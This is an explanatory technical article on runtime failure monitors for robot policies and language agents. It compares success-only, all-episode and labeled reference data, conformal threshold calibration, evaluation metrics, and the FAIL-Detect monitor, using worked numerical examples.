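# Defining normal behavior for runtime monitors: successful episodes, all episodes, or labeled failures

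## What a runtime monitor compares behavior with

A runtime monitor is a program that watches another system while it acts, scores its behavior, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers attach monitors to robots, self-driving cars, and language agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using software tools. Programs trained on data choose the actions in these systems, and they can fail in ways nobody foresaw. Many monitors therefore measure how far the current attempt departs from a record of past attempts, rather than checking for failures described in advance. What a monitor flags depends on whether that record contains only successful attempts, all attempts, or successes and failures with labels.

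Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, had two robot arms fold a red towel. Both arms make the first fold, and the right arm makes the second. The attempt counts as a success only if the towel ends up in the bottom right corner of the table. A learned program, called the policy, chooses the movements. It takes in camera images and the state of the robot, generates a short sequence of movements, carries out the first part, and then generates a new sequence. One attempt from start to end is an episode (papers also write rollout, run, trace or trajectory), and its outcome label is success or failure. The monitor computes one number at each decision. In a typical successful episode, the number stays low throughout. In one failed episode, it rose sharply as the second fold went wrong, passed the threshold, and set off the alarm.

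### Fitting the score and calibrating the threshold

A monitor learns what counts as normal from recorded episodes, called its reference data. Reference data is used in two separate steps. Fitting produces the formula that turns an observation into a score. Calibration sets the alarm threshold from the scores of a set of recorded episodes.

Fitting the score and calibrating the threshold can use different episodes. For the towel, Xu and colleagues fitted the score on the human demonstrations that had also trained the policy, then calibrated on 30 successful policy episodes from ordinary starts. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), Huang, Cai and colleagues made the same split for a surgical robot, fitting on expert demonstrations and calibrating on 19 successful policy episodes per task. The policy's successes had median scores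 2.2 to 8.4% lower than the experts' demonstrations, and a narrower spread, so a threshold taken from the experts would probably have been too high for the robot. FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), needs only a few successful policy episodes, which it uses for both steps.

A monitor can use a different mix of successes and failures to fit its score than to calibrate its threshold. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) fits a score on successes and failures together, then calibrates on successes alone. The consistency check in Sentinel, a monitor from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), has no fitted score. It measures how much the policy's successive plans disagree and uses successful episodes only to set the threshold. *EqC* (2026) also takes its score from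 the policy's own computations, but it calibrates on both outcomes. One of its rules picks the threshold that catches the most failures while keeping false alarms near 10%. When a paper describes a monitor as free of failure data, it is therefore worth checking both steps.

### Three choices of reference data

A success-only reference contains only episodes that achieved the task. An all-episode reference contains every recorded episode, regardless of outcome. A labeled reference contains successes and failures, each marked with its outcome. *SAFE* (2025) divides robot failure detection into methods that treat successful episodes as the norm and methods that train a classifier on both successes and failures. This division omits the all-episode reference.

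For a policy that learned by imitation, a success-only reference takes little extra work because the demonstrations already exist. Calibration takes a handful of extra episodes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) used 20 successes per task in simulation and 10 on a real robot. A person or an automatic check still has to confirm that those episodes succeeded. An all-episode reference avoids that step because it can use the raw log, but the monitor will then treat any failure that happens often enough as normal.

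Labeled failures are harder to collect than successful episodes. Römer and colleagues point out that collecting them on real robots can be unsafe. A good policy also produces few of them. The towel policy succeeded in 96% of its attempts from ordinary starts, and at that rate fifty failures would take about 1,250 attempts. Huang and colleagues had too few natural failures even though they needed them only to test their monitor. Of their 320 failed episodes, 90 arose naturally and they induced the other 230, for instance by forcing the gripper open, displacing tissue, or overlaying blood droplets on the camera image.

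Another difficulty is that failures vary. Xu and colleagues show a single policy failing in six ways at putting a square nut on a peg: the nut slips early, slips late, lands tilted in one of three ways, or never leaves the table. A classifier trained on some of these failures may miss the others, and kitchen tasks can fail in many more ways.

Failures also have to be labeled. Labeling a whole episode takes one judgment, but marking the step at which things went wrong takes an expert who goes through the recording. In an example from Park and colleagues, a robot grasps a carrot properly and fails only when placing it in a bowl. If every step of that episode is labeled "failure", the good grasp counts as a failure too. Failures are easier to collect and label in simulation, where nothing breaks and a program can check the outcome. *EqC*'s calibration set held 1,203 simulated episodes. However,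 simulated failures may not represent real ones well.

### Familiar or novel, success or failure

With a success-only or an all-episode reference, a monitor typically computes a novelty score, a number that rises as behavior becomes less like the reference data, but its operator wants to know whether the episode will fail. Xu and colleagues ran the towel policy 50 times from ordinary starts and 50 times from a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it. The training data contained no spatula and few crumpled towels, if any. The policy succeeded in 96% of the runs from ordinary starts and 58% of the others, so both familiar and novel starts led to some successes and some failures.

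| | Familiar start | Novel start |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 48 | 29 (harmless novelty) |
| Failure | 2 (familiar failure) | 21 |

A novelty score goes wrong in two cases. It triggers an unnecessary alarm for harmless novelty, where an unusual episode succeeds, and it stays low for a familiar failure, where a failed episode looks like the reference data. *EqC* describes both cases. An adaptable policy may cope with an unfamiliar scene by itself, in which case a human takeover only disrupts it, while ordinary setups often fail because a contact slips, something blocks the view, or small control errors add up.

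The grid is only approximate because it sorts episodes by how they began. A towel that starts flat can slip halfway through, and the rest of the episode may then look quite unlike the reference data. The word "harmless" is also debatable. Xu and colleagues noticed that successes under the altered conditions were often slow or jerky, and they suggest that some should perhaps count as failures.

A monitor that flagged every novel start and nothing else would catch 21 of the 23 failures, but it would also flag 29 of the 77 successes, so more than half of its alarms would be false. It would miss both failures that began from ordinary starts. It would catch most failures only because most failures in this test began from novel starts. Römer and colleagues found a similar weakness in two detectors of unfamiliar camera observations, which let only 58% and 54% of the successful episodes pass without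 an alarm. How rare an observation is and how likely it is to precede a failure are also mathematically different quantities.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Most of these monitors set their threshold by conformal prediction, a calibration method that bounds the false-alarm rate on new episodes of the same kind as the calibration ones. For the surgical robot, Huang and colleagues recorded the peak score in each of 19 successful episodes of a task and wanted at most 5% of new successful episodes to set off an alarm. For N calibration episodes and a false-alarm target α, the threshold is the peak score at rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. Here the rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 peak scores.

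This reasoning holds however the scores are distributed. If a new successful episode and the 19 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of the 20 is equally likely, the new one has a one-in-twenty chance of having the highest peak, and it crosses the threshold only if it does. Nineteen is also the smallest number of episodes that can support a 5% target. With 18, the formula gives rank 19, which does not exist, and with 39 it gives the second-highest peak. The "+ 1" counts the new episode. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a quantile without this correction, so it treats its false-alarm level as approximate.

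The 5% is an average over possible draws of calibration and test episodes, so the rate for a particular set of 19 episodes can be higher or lower. With a camera on the robot's wrist, the surgical monitor raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful test episodes. Both came from the same task, which had only 20 successful test episodes.

The bound also depends on new episodes resembling the old ones. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) study this problem for vision-language-action models, robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Clutter, different lighting or a reworded instruction can shift the scores enough to make the old threshold unreliable. When Xu and colleagues calibrated monitors on ordinary starts and tested them on altered ones on real robots, some monitors flagged nearly every episode, including successes. Recalibrating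 on successes from the altered setting can make the threshold reliable again, but new successes must be collected for each setting.

The guarantee doesn't cover how many failures a monitor catches, because the calculation used no failures. Three versions of Huang and colleagues' monitor kept the overall false-alarm rate under 5%, as would a monitor that never raised an alarm, but they caught very different shares of the failures. With the wrist camera, the monitor caught 95.6%. With a fixed camera overlooking the workspace, the same method and calibration procedure gave no false alarms and caught 46.2%. A different score from the same underlying model, based on the model's uncertainty about what the wrist camera would see next, also gave no false alarms and caught 4.1%.

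Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, calibrate on unsafe situations instead of successful ones, which bounds the share of unsafe situations that pass without a warning. For a miss rate of ε, they need roughly 1/ε unsafe examples. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the lowest possible bound as 1/(N + 1) for N unsafe episodes, which is about 3.8% for 25 episodes. This guarantee limits missed failures but not false alarms, so a monitor that always warns meets it trivially. It also requires collecting failures, and it covers only new failures of the kind already in the calibration set. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, concludes that a formal guarantee that Sentinel catches failures would require data from both successful and unsuccessful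 episodes.

### Measuring how well a monitor works

Calibrating a monitor on successful episodes doesn't determine what share of failures it will catch, so researchers measure that share on test episodes with known outcomes. A small experiment in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), with 11 failures and 8 successes on a stove task, can illustrate the usual measures.

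AUROC is the chance that a random failed episode scores higher than a random successful one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. The stove monitor's AUROC was 0.84. With eleven failures and eight successes, that means the failed episode scored higher in about 74 of the 88 possible pairs. The reported interval is wide, from 0.64 to 1.00, because there were so few episodes. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless in operation if its threshold is badly set.

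Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold. It is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that pass without an alarm. The stove monitor caught 8 of 11 failures and raised no alarm on 7 of 8 successes, which averages to 80%. Plain accuracy can mislead when failures are rare. On the 50 ordinary towel starts, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 96% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. Balanced accuracy can still hide a large gap between the two shares. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a monitor with a balanced accuracy of 71.2% that caught 98.3% of failures but let only 44.1% of successes pass without an alarm.

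Papers measure detection time, the time of the first alarm, from different starting points. Xu and colleagues measure from the start of the episode, while Huang and colleagues measure from the start of the failure and report an average of 0.98 seconds for their wrist-camera monitor. The stove monitor's alarms came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt. These figures are hard to compare, and an alarm shortly after a failure begins gives no advance warning of it. The alarm came an average of 0.44 seconds after the surgical robot dropped its needle, which is too late to prevent the drop but may be early enough to stop the arm.

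## Why unusual and failing are different: the mathematics and a worked example

Three quantities show how the choice of reference data changes what a monitor flags. The failure rate, r, is the share of all episodes that fail. Suppose each episode is assigned one behavior, x. Then p_s(x) is the share of successful episodes with behavior x, and p_f(x) is the share of failed episodes with that behavior. For continuous data such as camera images and joint angles, p_s and p_f are probability densities, but the argument is the same.

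A monitor with a success-only reference estimates p_s and raises an alarm where p_s is low. A monitor with an all-episode reference estimates how common a behavior is in the whole log, which is a weighted average:

p_all(x) = (1 − r) p_s(x) + r p_f(x)

A monitor fitted to all episodes raises an alarm where p_all is low. Failures contribute to p_all, so the more often a system fails in a particular way, the lower that failure's novelty score.

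The best failure predictor flags behaviors with a high ratio p_f(x)/p_s(x). Flagging x catches a share p_f(x) of failures but also interrupts a share p_s(x) of successes. With a fixed limit on false alarms, a monitor catches the most failures by first flagging the behaviors that give the most caught failures per false alarm. This is an informal version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard theorem about statistical tests. The ratio also ranks behaviors by failure rate, because the odds that an episode showing x fails are r/(1 − r) times p_f(x)/p_s(x), and the overall failure rate r is the same for every behavior.

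A success-only monitor estimates only p_s, the denominator of that ratio. Ranking behaviors by low p_s is guaranteed to give the best order only if p_f is the same for every behavior. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) point out in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* that most work on novelty detection assumes this without stating it.

### A log of 1,000 episodes

In an invented log, a robot attempts the same task 1,000 times and shows four behaviors. It fails 270 times, so the failure rate r is 0.27.

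| Behavior | Episodes | Failures | Failure rate | p_all | p_s | p_f/p_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the usual routine | 600 | 12 | 2% | 0.600 | 0.805 | 0.06 |
| B, a stall | 250 | 245 | 98% | 0.250 | 0.007 | 132 |
| C, an unusual grasp | 20 | 1 | 5% | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.14 |
| D, a less common routine | 130 | 12 | 9.2% | 0.130 | 0.162 | 0.27 |

The all-episode score ranks the behaviors C, D, B, A from most to least suspect. The success-only score ranks them B, C, D, A, and the true failure rates rank them B, D, C, A. The next table shows the number of failures caught and false alarms as the threshold drops to flag one more behavior at a time.

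| Behaviors flagged | All-episode score | Success-only score | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | C: 1 caught, 19 false | B: 245 caught, 5 false | B: 245 caught, 5 false |
| Top two | C, D: 13 caught, 137 false | B, C: 246 caught, 24 false | B, D: 257 caught, 123 false |
| Top three | C, D, B: 258 caught, 142 false | B, C, D: 258 caught, 142 false | B, D, C: 258 caught, 142 false |

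Suppose the operator will accept alarms on at most 5% of the 730 successful episodes, or 36 false alarms. The all-episode monitor can then flag only C, which catches one of the 270 failures. The success-only monitor can flag B and C, which catches 246. A monitor that used the true failure rates could flag every stall and a random quarter of the D episodes, which would catch about 248 failures with about 35 false alarms.

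The all-episode score still has an AUROC of 0.80. Of the 730 successes, 588 belong to A, the most common behavior, and they score lower than every failed episode outside A. These success-failure pairs keep the AUROC high even though the monitor misses almost every failure at the threshold the operator would use.

The success-only score has an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.966 for ranking by the true failure rates. Its only error is ranking C, the unusual grasp, above D, the less common routine. C is rarer among successes, but D fails nearly twice as often. This error lowers AUROC only slightly because most failures are stalls, which almost never occur in successful episodes. A success-only monitor's AUROC would fall much more if the main failure looked like a common success.

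### How rare failures have to be

The all-episode density differs from the success-only density by r(p_f − p_s), so the two are nearly equal when the failure rate r is small. But a monitor raises alarms where p_s is close to zero, and there even a small difference can change how behaviors rank by density. With the table's values of p_s and p_f and a failure rate of 1%, p_all for the stall is 0.016, more than double its p_s.

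If only the failure rate r changes, the all-episode score ranks behaviors in the same order as the success-only score until r reaches about 2.1%. Above that, stalls are more common in the log than the unusual grasp, so the monitor ranks the grasp as more suspect than a stall. Above 15%, stalls are also more common than D, and above 48% the monitor scores stalls as the most normal behavior.

These limits depend on how concentrated the failures are, and the worst case for an all-episode reference is a policy that keeps making the same mistake. In the example, 91% of failures are stalls, so even a low failure rate adds a lot of weight to one behavior. If the failures were spread over hundreds of different behaviors, each would add very little to p_all, and an all-episode monitor could tolerate a higher failure rate.

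### A behavior that nobody has recorded

Now suppose the robot performs behavior E, which appears nowhere in the log. Both p_s(E) and p_all(E) are zero, so both novelty scores rank E highest and flag it at any threshold. A classifier trained on labeled successes and failures has no example of E, so its output depends on which recorded behavior E resembles in the classifier's inputs. It may assign a high probability to success.

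Nobody can tell from the log whether E fails. Raising an alarm on E means assuming that unfamiliar behavior is riskier than familiar behavior. That assumption is often sensible, especially for a system that is new or works near people, because engineers can't label a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet. A novelty score can catch the first instance of a new kind of failure, but it also causes false alarms on harmless new behavior.

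### Recovering the right order without failure labels

An engineer with both densities can recover the order of the true failure rates without labeling a single failure. Dividing the formula for p_all by p_s gives

p_all(x)/p_s(x) = (1 − r) + r × p_f(x)/p_s(x)

Since r is the same for every behavior, the left side increases with p_f/p_s. In the example, this ratio is 36.5 for B, 0.804 for D, 0.768 for C, and 0.745 for A, which matches the order of the true failure rates. The ratio is much higher for B, the stall, because stalls make up 25% of the log but less than 1% of the successes, so nearly all stalls must have been failures.

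This requires a log of episodes without outcome labels and a sample of episodes known to be successes, which can be much smaller than the log. If someone had marked every success in the log, the remaining episodes would be the failures, and an ordinary classifier would be enough.

*Novelty detection* (Scott and Blanchard, 2009) presented an early version of this argument, and Blanchard and colleagues developed it in full a year later. Their method trains a classifier to tell a sample of normal data from an unlabeled sample that contains some novelties, treating every unlabeled item as novel. The main theorem is that, for any limit on false alarms, the classifier that best separates the two samples within that limit also misses the fewest novelties. The user doesn't need to know what share of the unlabeled data is novel or what the novelties look like.

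For a runtime monitor, "normal" means successful and "novel" means failed. The theorem then has these conditions:

- The log must contain some failures. Without any, the two samples come from the same distribution, and the classifier can only guess.
- The set of classifiers must include one that uses up the false-alarm limit exactly and also misses as few failures as any classifier in the set can within that limit. Flagging a random share of borderline cases, as with the D episodes above, is one way to achieve this.
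- The known successes must come from the same distribution as the successes hidden in the log.

The last condition is the hardest to meet in robotics. If the known successes are human demonstrations and the log comes from the policy, the classifier can tell the two sets apart by how humans and the policy move, which may have little to do with failure. The same happens if the camera or lighting changed between the two recordings. A sample of the policy's own successes, collected over the same period as the log, would avoid most of these problems.

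The theorem also compares exact distributions, while an engineer has to estimate them. Among 100 verified successes from the example, an average of 2.6 will show the unusual grasp. If two do, the ratio for C is 1.0 and C ranks second, but if three do, the ratio is 0.67 and C ranks last. The stall stays first either way, since even one stall in the sample gives it a ratio of 25. A small sample can therefore reveal a frequent failure but can't reliably order C and D. Estimation is harder when failures are rare. Blanchard and colleagues prove a bound in which an error in separating the two samples can become an error up to 1/r times as large in the rate of missed failures. That factor is 3.7 in the example and 100 at a failure rate of 1%.

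Their experiments show the same dependence. They took 18 standard classification datasets, treated one class as normal and the other as novel, and compared five methods. The baseline modeled only the normal data and flagged points in low-density regions. On a dataset with 60 input variables, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.415, worse than guessing. Their method reached 0.935 when half of the unlabeled data was novel, 0.702 at 20%, and 0.630 at 10%. On a dataset with two variables, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.924, and their method beat it only when half of the unlabeled data was novel. Across all 18 datasets, their method had the best average rank at 50% novelties and the worst at 10%. At 10%, some of the unlabeled samples contained fewer than ten novelties.

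Behavior E is a problem for the ratio too, because p_all(E)/p_s(E) is zero divided by zero. The same paper suggests mixing a few artificial data points, spread evenly over the possible inputs, into the unlabeled sample. In the example, we could add five artificial episodes to the log, one for each behavior from A to E. E then appears in the log but not among the successes, so its ratio is infinite and it ranks first, while the other four keep their correct order. With fifty artificial episodes, ten per behavior, E still ranks first but C overtakes D, because ten extra episodes are a large addition to C, which occurred only 20 times. In the paper's experiments, versions with artificial points had the best average ranks when 10% or 20% of the unlabeled data was novel.

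The two samples also give a lower bound on the failure rate, which is one minus the smallest ratio. In the example, this is 1 − 0.745, or 25.5%, slightly below the true 27%. The bound is lower because the calculation counts A's 12 failures as successes, since the two samples provide no way to distinguish them from A's 588 actual successes. For continuous data, Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful upper bound exists without further assumptions, because failures can resemble successes arbitrarily closely. An unlabeled log can therefore provide evidence of failures but can't rule them out.

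### Failures hidden in the reference data

Researchers in anomaly detection call failures in supposedly normal training data "contamination". *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) notes that methods commonly assume clean training data, which is rarely available in practice because nobody knows the anomalies beforehand. As the contaminated share grows, the model shifts toward the anomalous data and separates it less well from normal data. A success-only reference can also be contaminated if the check for success is unreliable.

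Contamination mainly makes a monitor miss failures that resemble the ones in its training data. *IMPACT* (2026), a study of anomalies in time series, contaminated training sets at rates from 2% to 10%. It explains that models trained on such data treat test anomalies as normal when they look like the contaminating samples, and so miss more anomalies. The stall in the example is an extreme case because failed stalls make up almost a quarter of the log. *Serial-OE* (2025) tested detectors of abnormal machine sounds, and all of them did worse as more abnormal recordings entered the normal training data.

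How much contamination a monitor tolerates also depends on how it represents normal data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, studied a monitor for image classifiers that draws the smallest box around the internal features of the training images in each class and rejects any image outside it, so one stray training image can stretch the box. One of their classifiers got only 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, too few to change most density estimates noticeably. But when they fitted the monitor without the misclassified training images, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77% across 54 test conditions, while the share of its alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%. This small but consistent gain came from using outcomes to clean the reference data.

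Training data is harder to clean when the outcomes are unknown. *RoCA* (2025) describes three existing approaches to training on contaminated data. One lets a portion of the training samples fall outside the boundary of normal data. Another trains a model, gives zero weight to the samples that fit it worst, and trains again. The third keeps the suspected anomalies and trains the model to separate them from the rest. *IMPACT* also uses suspected anomalies. It estimates how each training sample influences the model and relabels the suspicious ones. On some datasets, its performance improved as contamination increased.

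These approaches work only if the contaminating samples stand out from the rest of the training data. In the example log, the least typical 2% of episodes are the 20 unusual grasps. Discarding them would remove 19 successes and one failure, and leave all 245 failed stalls. Methods designed for a few anomalies can't be expected to fix an all-episode reference when one type of failure is common.

### The same argument in image classification

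Research on image classifiers has also mixed up novelty and failure. An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the data used to fit the model. A classifier trained on cats and dogs can't label a frog correctly, so it makes sense to reject the frog. Many researchers therefore treated detecting such inputs as a way to catch a classifier's errors. In 2017, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel tested one simple score on both tasks: the classifier's probability for its top choice, usually called softmax confidence. But as Guérin and colleagues observe, Hendrycks and Gimpel treated the two tasks as separate problems and didn't ask whether one could stand in for the other.

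Guérin and colleagues tested that directly. They called the inputs that a particular classifier gets wrong "out-of-model-scope". They then used the known source of each image to simulate a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which rejected every image from the unfamiliar datasets and accepted every image from the familiar one. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the classifier was wrong on all of them by definition, which is the most favorable case for the detector. Even so, in most of these tests the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. With altered images, such as blurred or brightened ones, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. The missed errors correspond to the familiar failures in the towel experiment, and the rejected correct answers correspond to its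 harmless novelties.

They also found that the boundary of the distribution is partly arbitrary. Brightening the test images in steps lowered one classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. It is hard to say which step made the images out-of-distribution, but each of the classifier's answers is still either right or wrong.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) criticizes how researchers score failure detectors. Many researchers say their goal is to catch a classifier's failures, but then test whether a score separates one dataset from another. This test uses the outlier label in place of the failure label, so a detector earns credit for accepting a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong.

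AUROC computed on real failure labels can mislead if a detection method also changes the classifier. A method that makes the classifier worse can add failures that are easy to spot, which raises its AUROC. Jaeger and colleagues recommend averaging the error rate among accepted answers over all thresholds. Lower values are better, and a less accurate classifier raises the value. They compared methods from several research communities on familiar images, altered images, and new classes, and softmax confidence did best overall. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) later adopted their definition of the task, which is to accept correct answers even on altered images and to reject errors whatever their cause.

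*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains the mismatch mathematically by giving the best rejection rule for each aim. To catch errors on familiar classes, a classifier should reject an input when the probability of its most likely class is below 1 − c, where c is the penalty for rejecting an answer relative to the penalty for an error. To catch unfamiliar inputs, it should reject when p(x|in)/p(x|out) is low, which is the ratio of the input's density among familiar inputs to its density among unfamiliar ones. Like p_f/p_s, this is a likelihood ratio, but it compares different groups.

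Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two classes whose measurements each form a bell curve. Errors concentrate between the curves, where either class is plausible. Unfamiliar inputs can also lie there, but they also lie far out on either side, where the classifier is very confident. A score that detects unfamiliar inputs well in the outer regions therefore may not help detect errors between the curves.

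In their tests on 100 classes of small images, softmax confidence separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.849. Two popular out-of-distribution scores, energy and ODIN, reached 0.768 and 0.690 on the same network. The results show that switching from softmax confidence to such a score makes errors on familiar images harder to catch. Because the tests contained only images from known classes, they don't settle which score would catch more errors where unfamiliar images are common.

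In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared scores on classifiers that recognize human actions from video and optical flow, a measure of motion between frames. On the largest of their datasets, energy had an AUROC of 0.801 and softmax confidence had 0.873. On a dataset of kitchen activities, the two were nearly equal, at 0.767 and 0.765, so energy isn't always worse.

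In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept that the two aims differ and propose two scores, each with its own threshold. The system accepts an answer only if the input looks familiar enough and the classifier is confident enough. With the best thresholds, this can't do worse than either score alone, because either threshold can be set low enough to reject nothing. In their experiments, the second score helped when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but helped little when they were similar. For their main measure, they pick the best pair of thresholds using the test labels. A deployed system has to set its thresholds beforehand, so it would probably gain less.

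In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that many of these scores are also poor at detecting novelty. They trained a network on images of airplanes, cats, and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its internal features for the two overlapped, and a standard distance score separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. This qualifies the case for novelty detection on behavior E, because a novelty score flags E only if the features it uses differ between E and the recorded behaviors, and features learned for another purpose may not differ.

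### The two aims in a robot monitor

Papers on robot monitors still combine detecting unusual episodes with predicting failure. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) aim to detect when a robot policy is unlikely to complete its task. They define a runtime monitor as a function that measures how much an episode differs from "successful or 'nominal' data". This is a novelty score that uses only successful episodes as its reference. Whether it predicts failure depends on which differences the monitor measures.

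Their monitor uses the policy's internal activations to estimate how much of the task remains, and raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind the average successful episode. It learns only from successful episodes. In simulation, its AUROC was 0.909 on the tasks it was fitted on and 0.900 on new tasks. For a score that measures how unfamiliar the camera images are, AUROC fell from 0.874 to 0.661 in the same comparison. A new task makes the images look different whether or not the robot succeeds, while falling behind is more closely connected to failing.

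The progress score can also miss failures. On a real robot that poured coffee beans into a bowl, its AUROC for telling failed moments from successful ones was 0.26, well below guessing. The task had only 20 test episodes, so the exact figure means little, but Bhardwaj and colleagues plausibly suggest that it was low because beans can spill by chance while the robot moves just as it does in successful episodes, and because the spill takes up only a small part of the image.

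## A robot monitor fitted to successes only: FAIL-Detect

Engineers can build FAIL-Detect, the monitor that Xu and colleagues attached to their towel-folding robot, without recording any failures. Xu and colleagues leave failures out because a policy trained by imitation learns from successful demonstrations, "making failed trajectories OOD", or out-of-distribution. A novelty score would be enough to detect failures if failed episodes always looked unlike the demonstrations and successful ones never did.

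The score comes from human demonstrations, and the threshold comes from the policy's own successful episodes. An engineer can replace either one and keep the other, which let Xu and colleagues compare nine scores.

### Learning a score from demonstrations

At each decision, the monitor uses the two most recent observations, which combine camera image features with the robot's state. For the towel task, these observations contain 4,176 numbers in total. Some scores also use the movements the policy has just planned.

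The score that did best overall, logpZO, uses a flow model, a network that gradually turns one kind of data into another, in this case observations into random noise. Each training step takes an observation O from a demonstration and draws noise Z, a list of random numbers as long as O and averaging zero. It then mixes the two as O + s(Z − O), where s is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture and s, and learns to output Z − O, the direction from the observation to the noise.

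At runtime, the monitor gives the network a new observation with s = 0 and adds the output, f(O, 0), to the observation. The score is the squared length of the result:

score = ‖O + f(O, 0)‖²

Because the procedure follows the flow in a single step, logpZO mostly measures the network's error on unfamiliar input. Xu and colleagues explain that a familiar observation should end up close to typical noise, while an unfamiliar one may end up far from it, but that describes a flow followed in many small steps. At s = 0 the mixture contains no noise, so the network has no information about which Z the computer drew. Its best output is the average direction, −O, which gives a score of zero. Suppose an observation were one number and every demonstration had a value near 3. A well-trained network would output about −3 there. At 8, where it had no training, it might output −5, for a score of (8 − 5)²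 = 9.

So logpZO should tend to be high for observations that are rare among successes, but it doesn't estimate how common an observation is. Another of the nine scores, lopO, does. This requires tracking how much the flow stretches or compresses the space around each observation, which is hard when an observation consists of thousands of numbers. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) compared how well the two scores tell unusual camera frames from normal ones. On a soldering robot, logpZO had an AUROC of 0.826 and lopO had 0.762. On ten household and factory tasks, logpZO had 0.652 and lopO had 0.583.

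Random network distillation (RND) is explicitly based on prediction error. It trains one network on the demonstrations to reproduce the outputs of a second network, whose random weights stay fixed, and the score is the squared difference between the two outputs. Training makes this difference small on inputs like the demonstrations but doesn't constrain it on other inputs.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced the technique as a way for learning agents to recognize new situations. In a small demonstration, a network trained on images of zeros mixed with images of one other digit. Its error on new images of the other digit was smaller when the mix contained more images of that digit. The paper also raises the objection that a sufficiently powerful training method might find a network that copies the random network on every input, which would make the score useless.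 The digit results suggest that this didn't happen in the demonstration.

In FAIL-Detect, the RND score uses both the observations and the planned movements, so an odd plan in a familiar scene can raise it. The logpZO score uses only the observations.

### A threshold that changes during the episode

Scores rise and fall over the course of a task, so FAIL-Detect's threshold changes with time. For the towel task in familiar conditions, Xu and colleagues used seven of the policy's 30 successful calibration episodes to compute the average score at each time step. For each of the other 23, they found the largest amount by which its score exceeded that average at any step. With 23 episodes and a 5% false-alarm target, conformal prediction takes the largest of these amounts as the margin, and the threshold at each step is the average plus that margin. In the simulated tasks, the margin was wider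 at steps where the calibration scores varied more.

A changing threshold can catch a failure earlier, because a score that would be normal late in a task may be suspicious at the start. Xu and colleagues tried it on the consistency check from Sentinel, which originally had a constant threshold. On a task with a square nut, the average time of the first alarm fell from 352 steps to 119. Successful episodes averaged 151 steps, so with the constant threshold the average first alarm came after the robot should have finished. The changing threshold wasn't always better. On another task with a displaced camera, one accuracy measure fell from 0.72 to 0.46.

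### How the scores ranked

The simulated tasks were placing a square nut on a rod, moving a can between bins, passing a hammer from one arm to another, and assembling a frame. Xu and colleagues tested each task in ordinary conditions and with a camera that jumped up 10 cm partway through. For their main policy, they ran 1,000 test episodes per task in ordinary conditions and 2,000 with the camera jump.

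The real tasks were folding the towel and cleaning up a spill, in which one arm stands a fallen cup upright and the other wipes the table with a cloth. The changed conditions were the crumpled towel with a spatula beside it, and a green cloth instead of the white and gray ones in the training data. In another test, a person pulled the towel out of place after the first fold. Each of these settings had at most 50 test episodes.

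Xu and colleagues took the best score in each setting, and its balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. Picking the best score requires knowing the test outcomes, so an engineer who has to choose one score beforehand should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

logpZO was the most consistent. Counting two accuracy measures in each of eight simulated settings, it was among the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons, while RND was in 10 and the Sentinel check in 9. On the real robots, logpZO came first in 7 of 12 comparisons and RND in none, although RND was in the top three in 8. The Sentinel check was too slow to run there. On the nut task it took 1.45 seconds per decision, compared with 0.04 for logpZO.

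One of the two measures, weighted accuracy, favors monitors that raise many alarms. Xu and colleagues define it as the share of failures caught times the policy's success rate, plus the share of successes that raise no alarm times its failure rate. The policy succeeded in 98% of episodes of the can task in ordinary conditions, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would score 0.98. logpZO did especially well on this measure, while RND balanced the two kinds of error better. logpZO's lead in the rankings therefore means less if false alarms are a serious problem.

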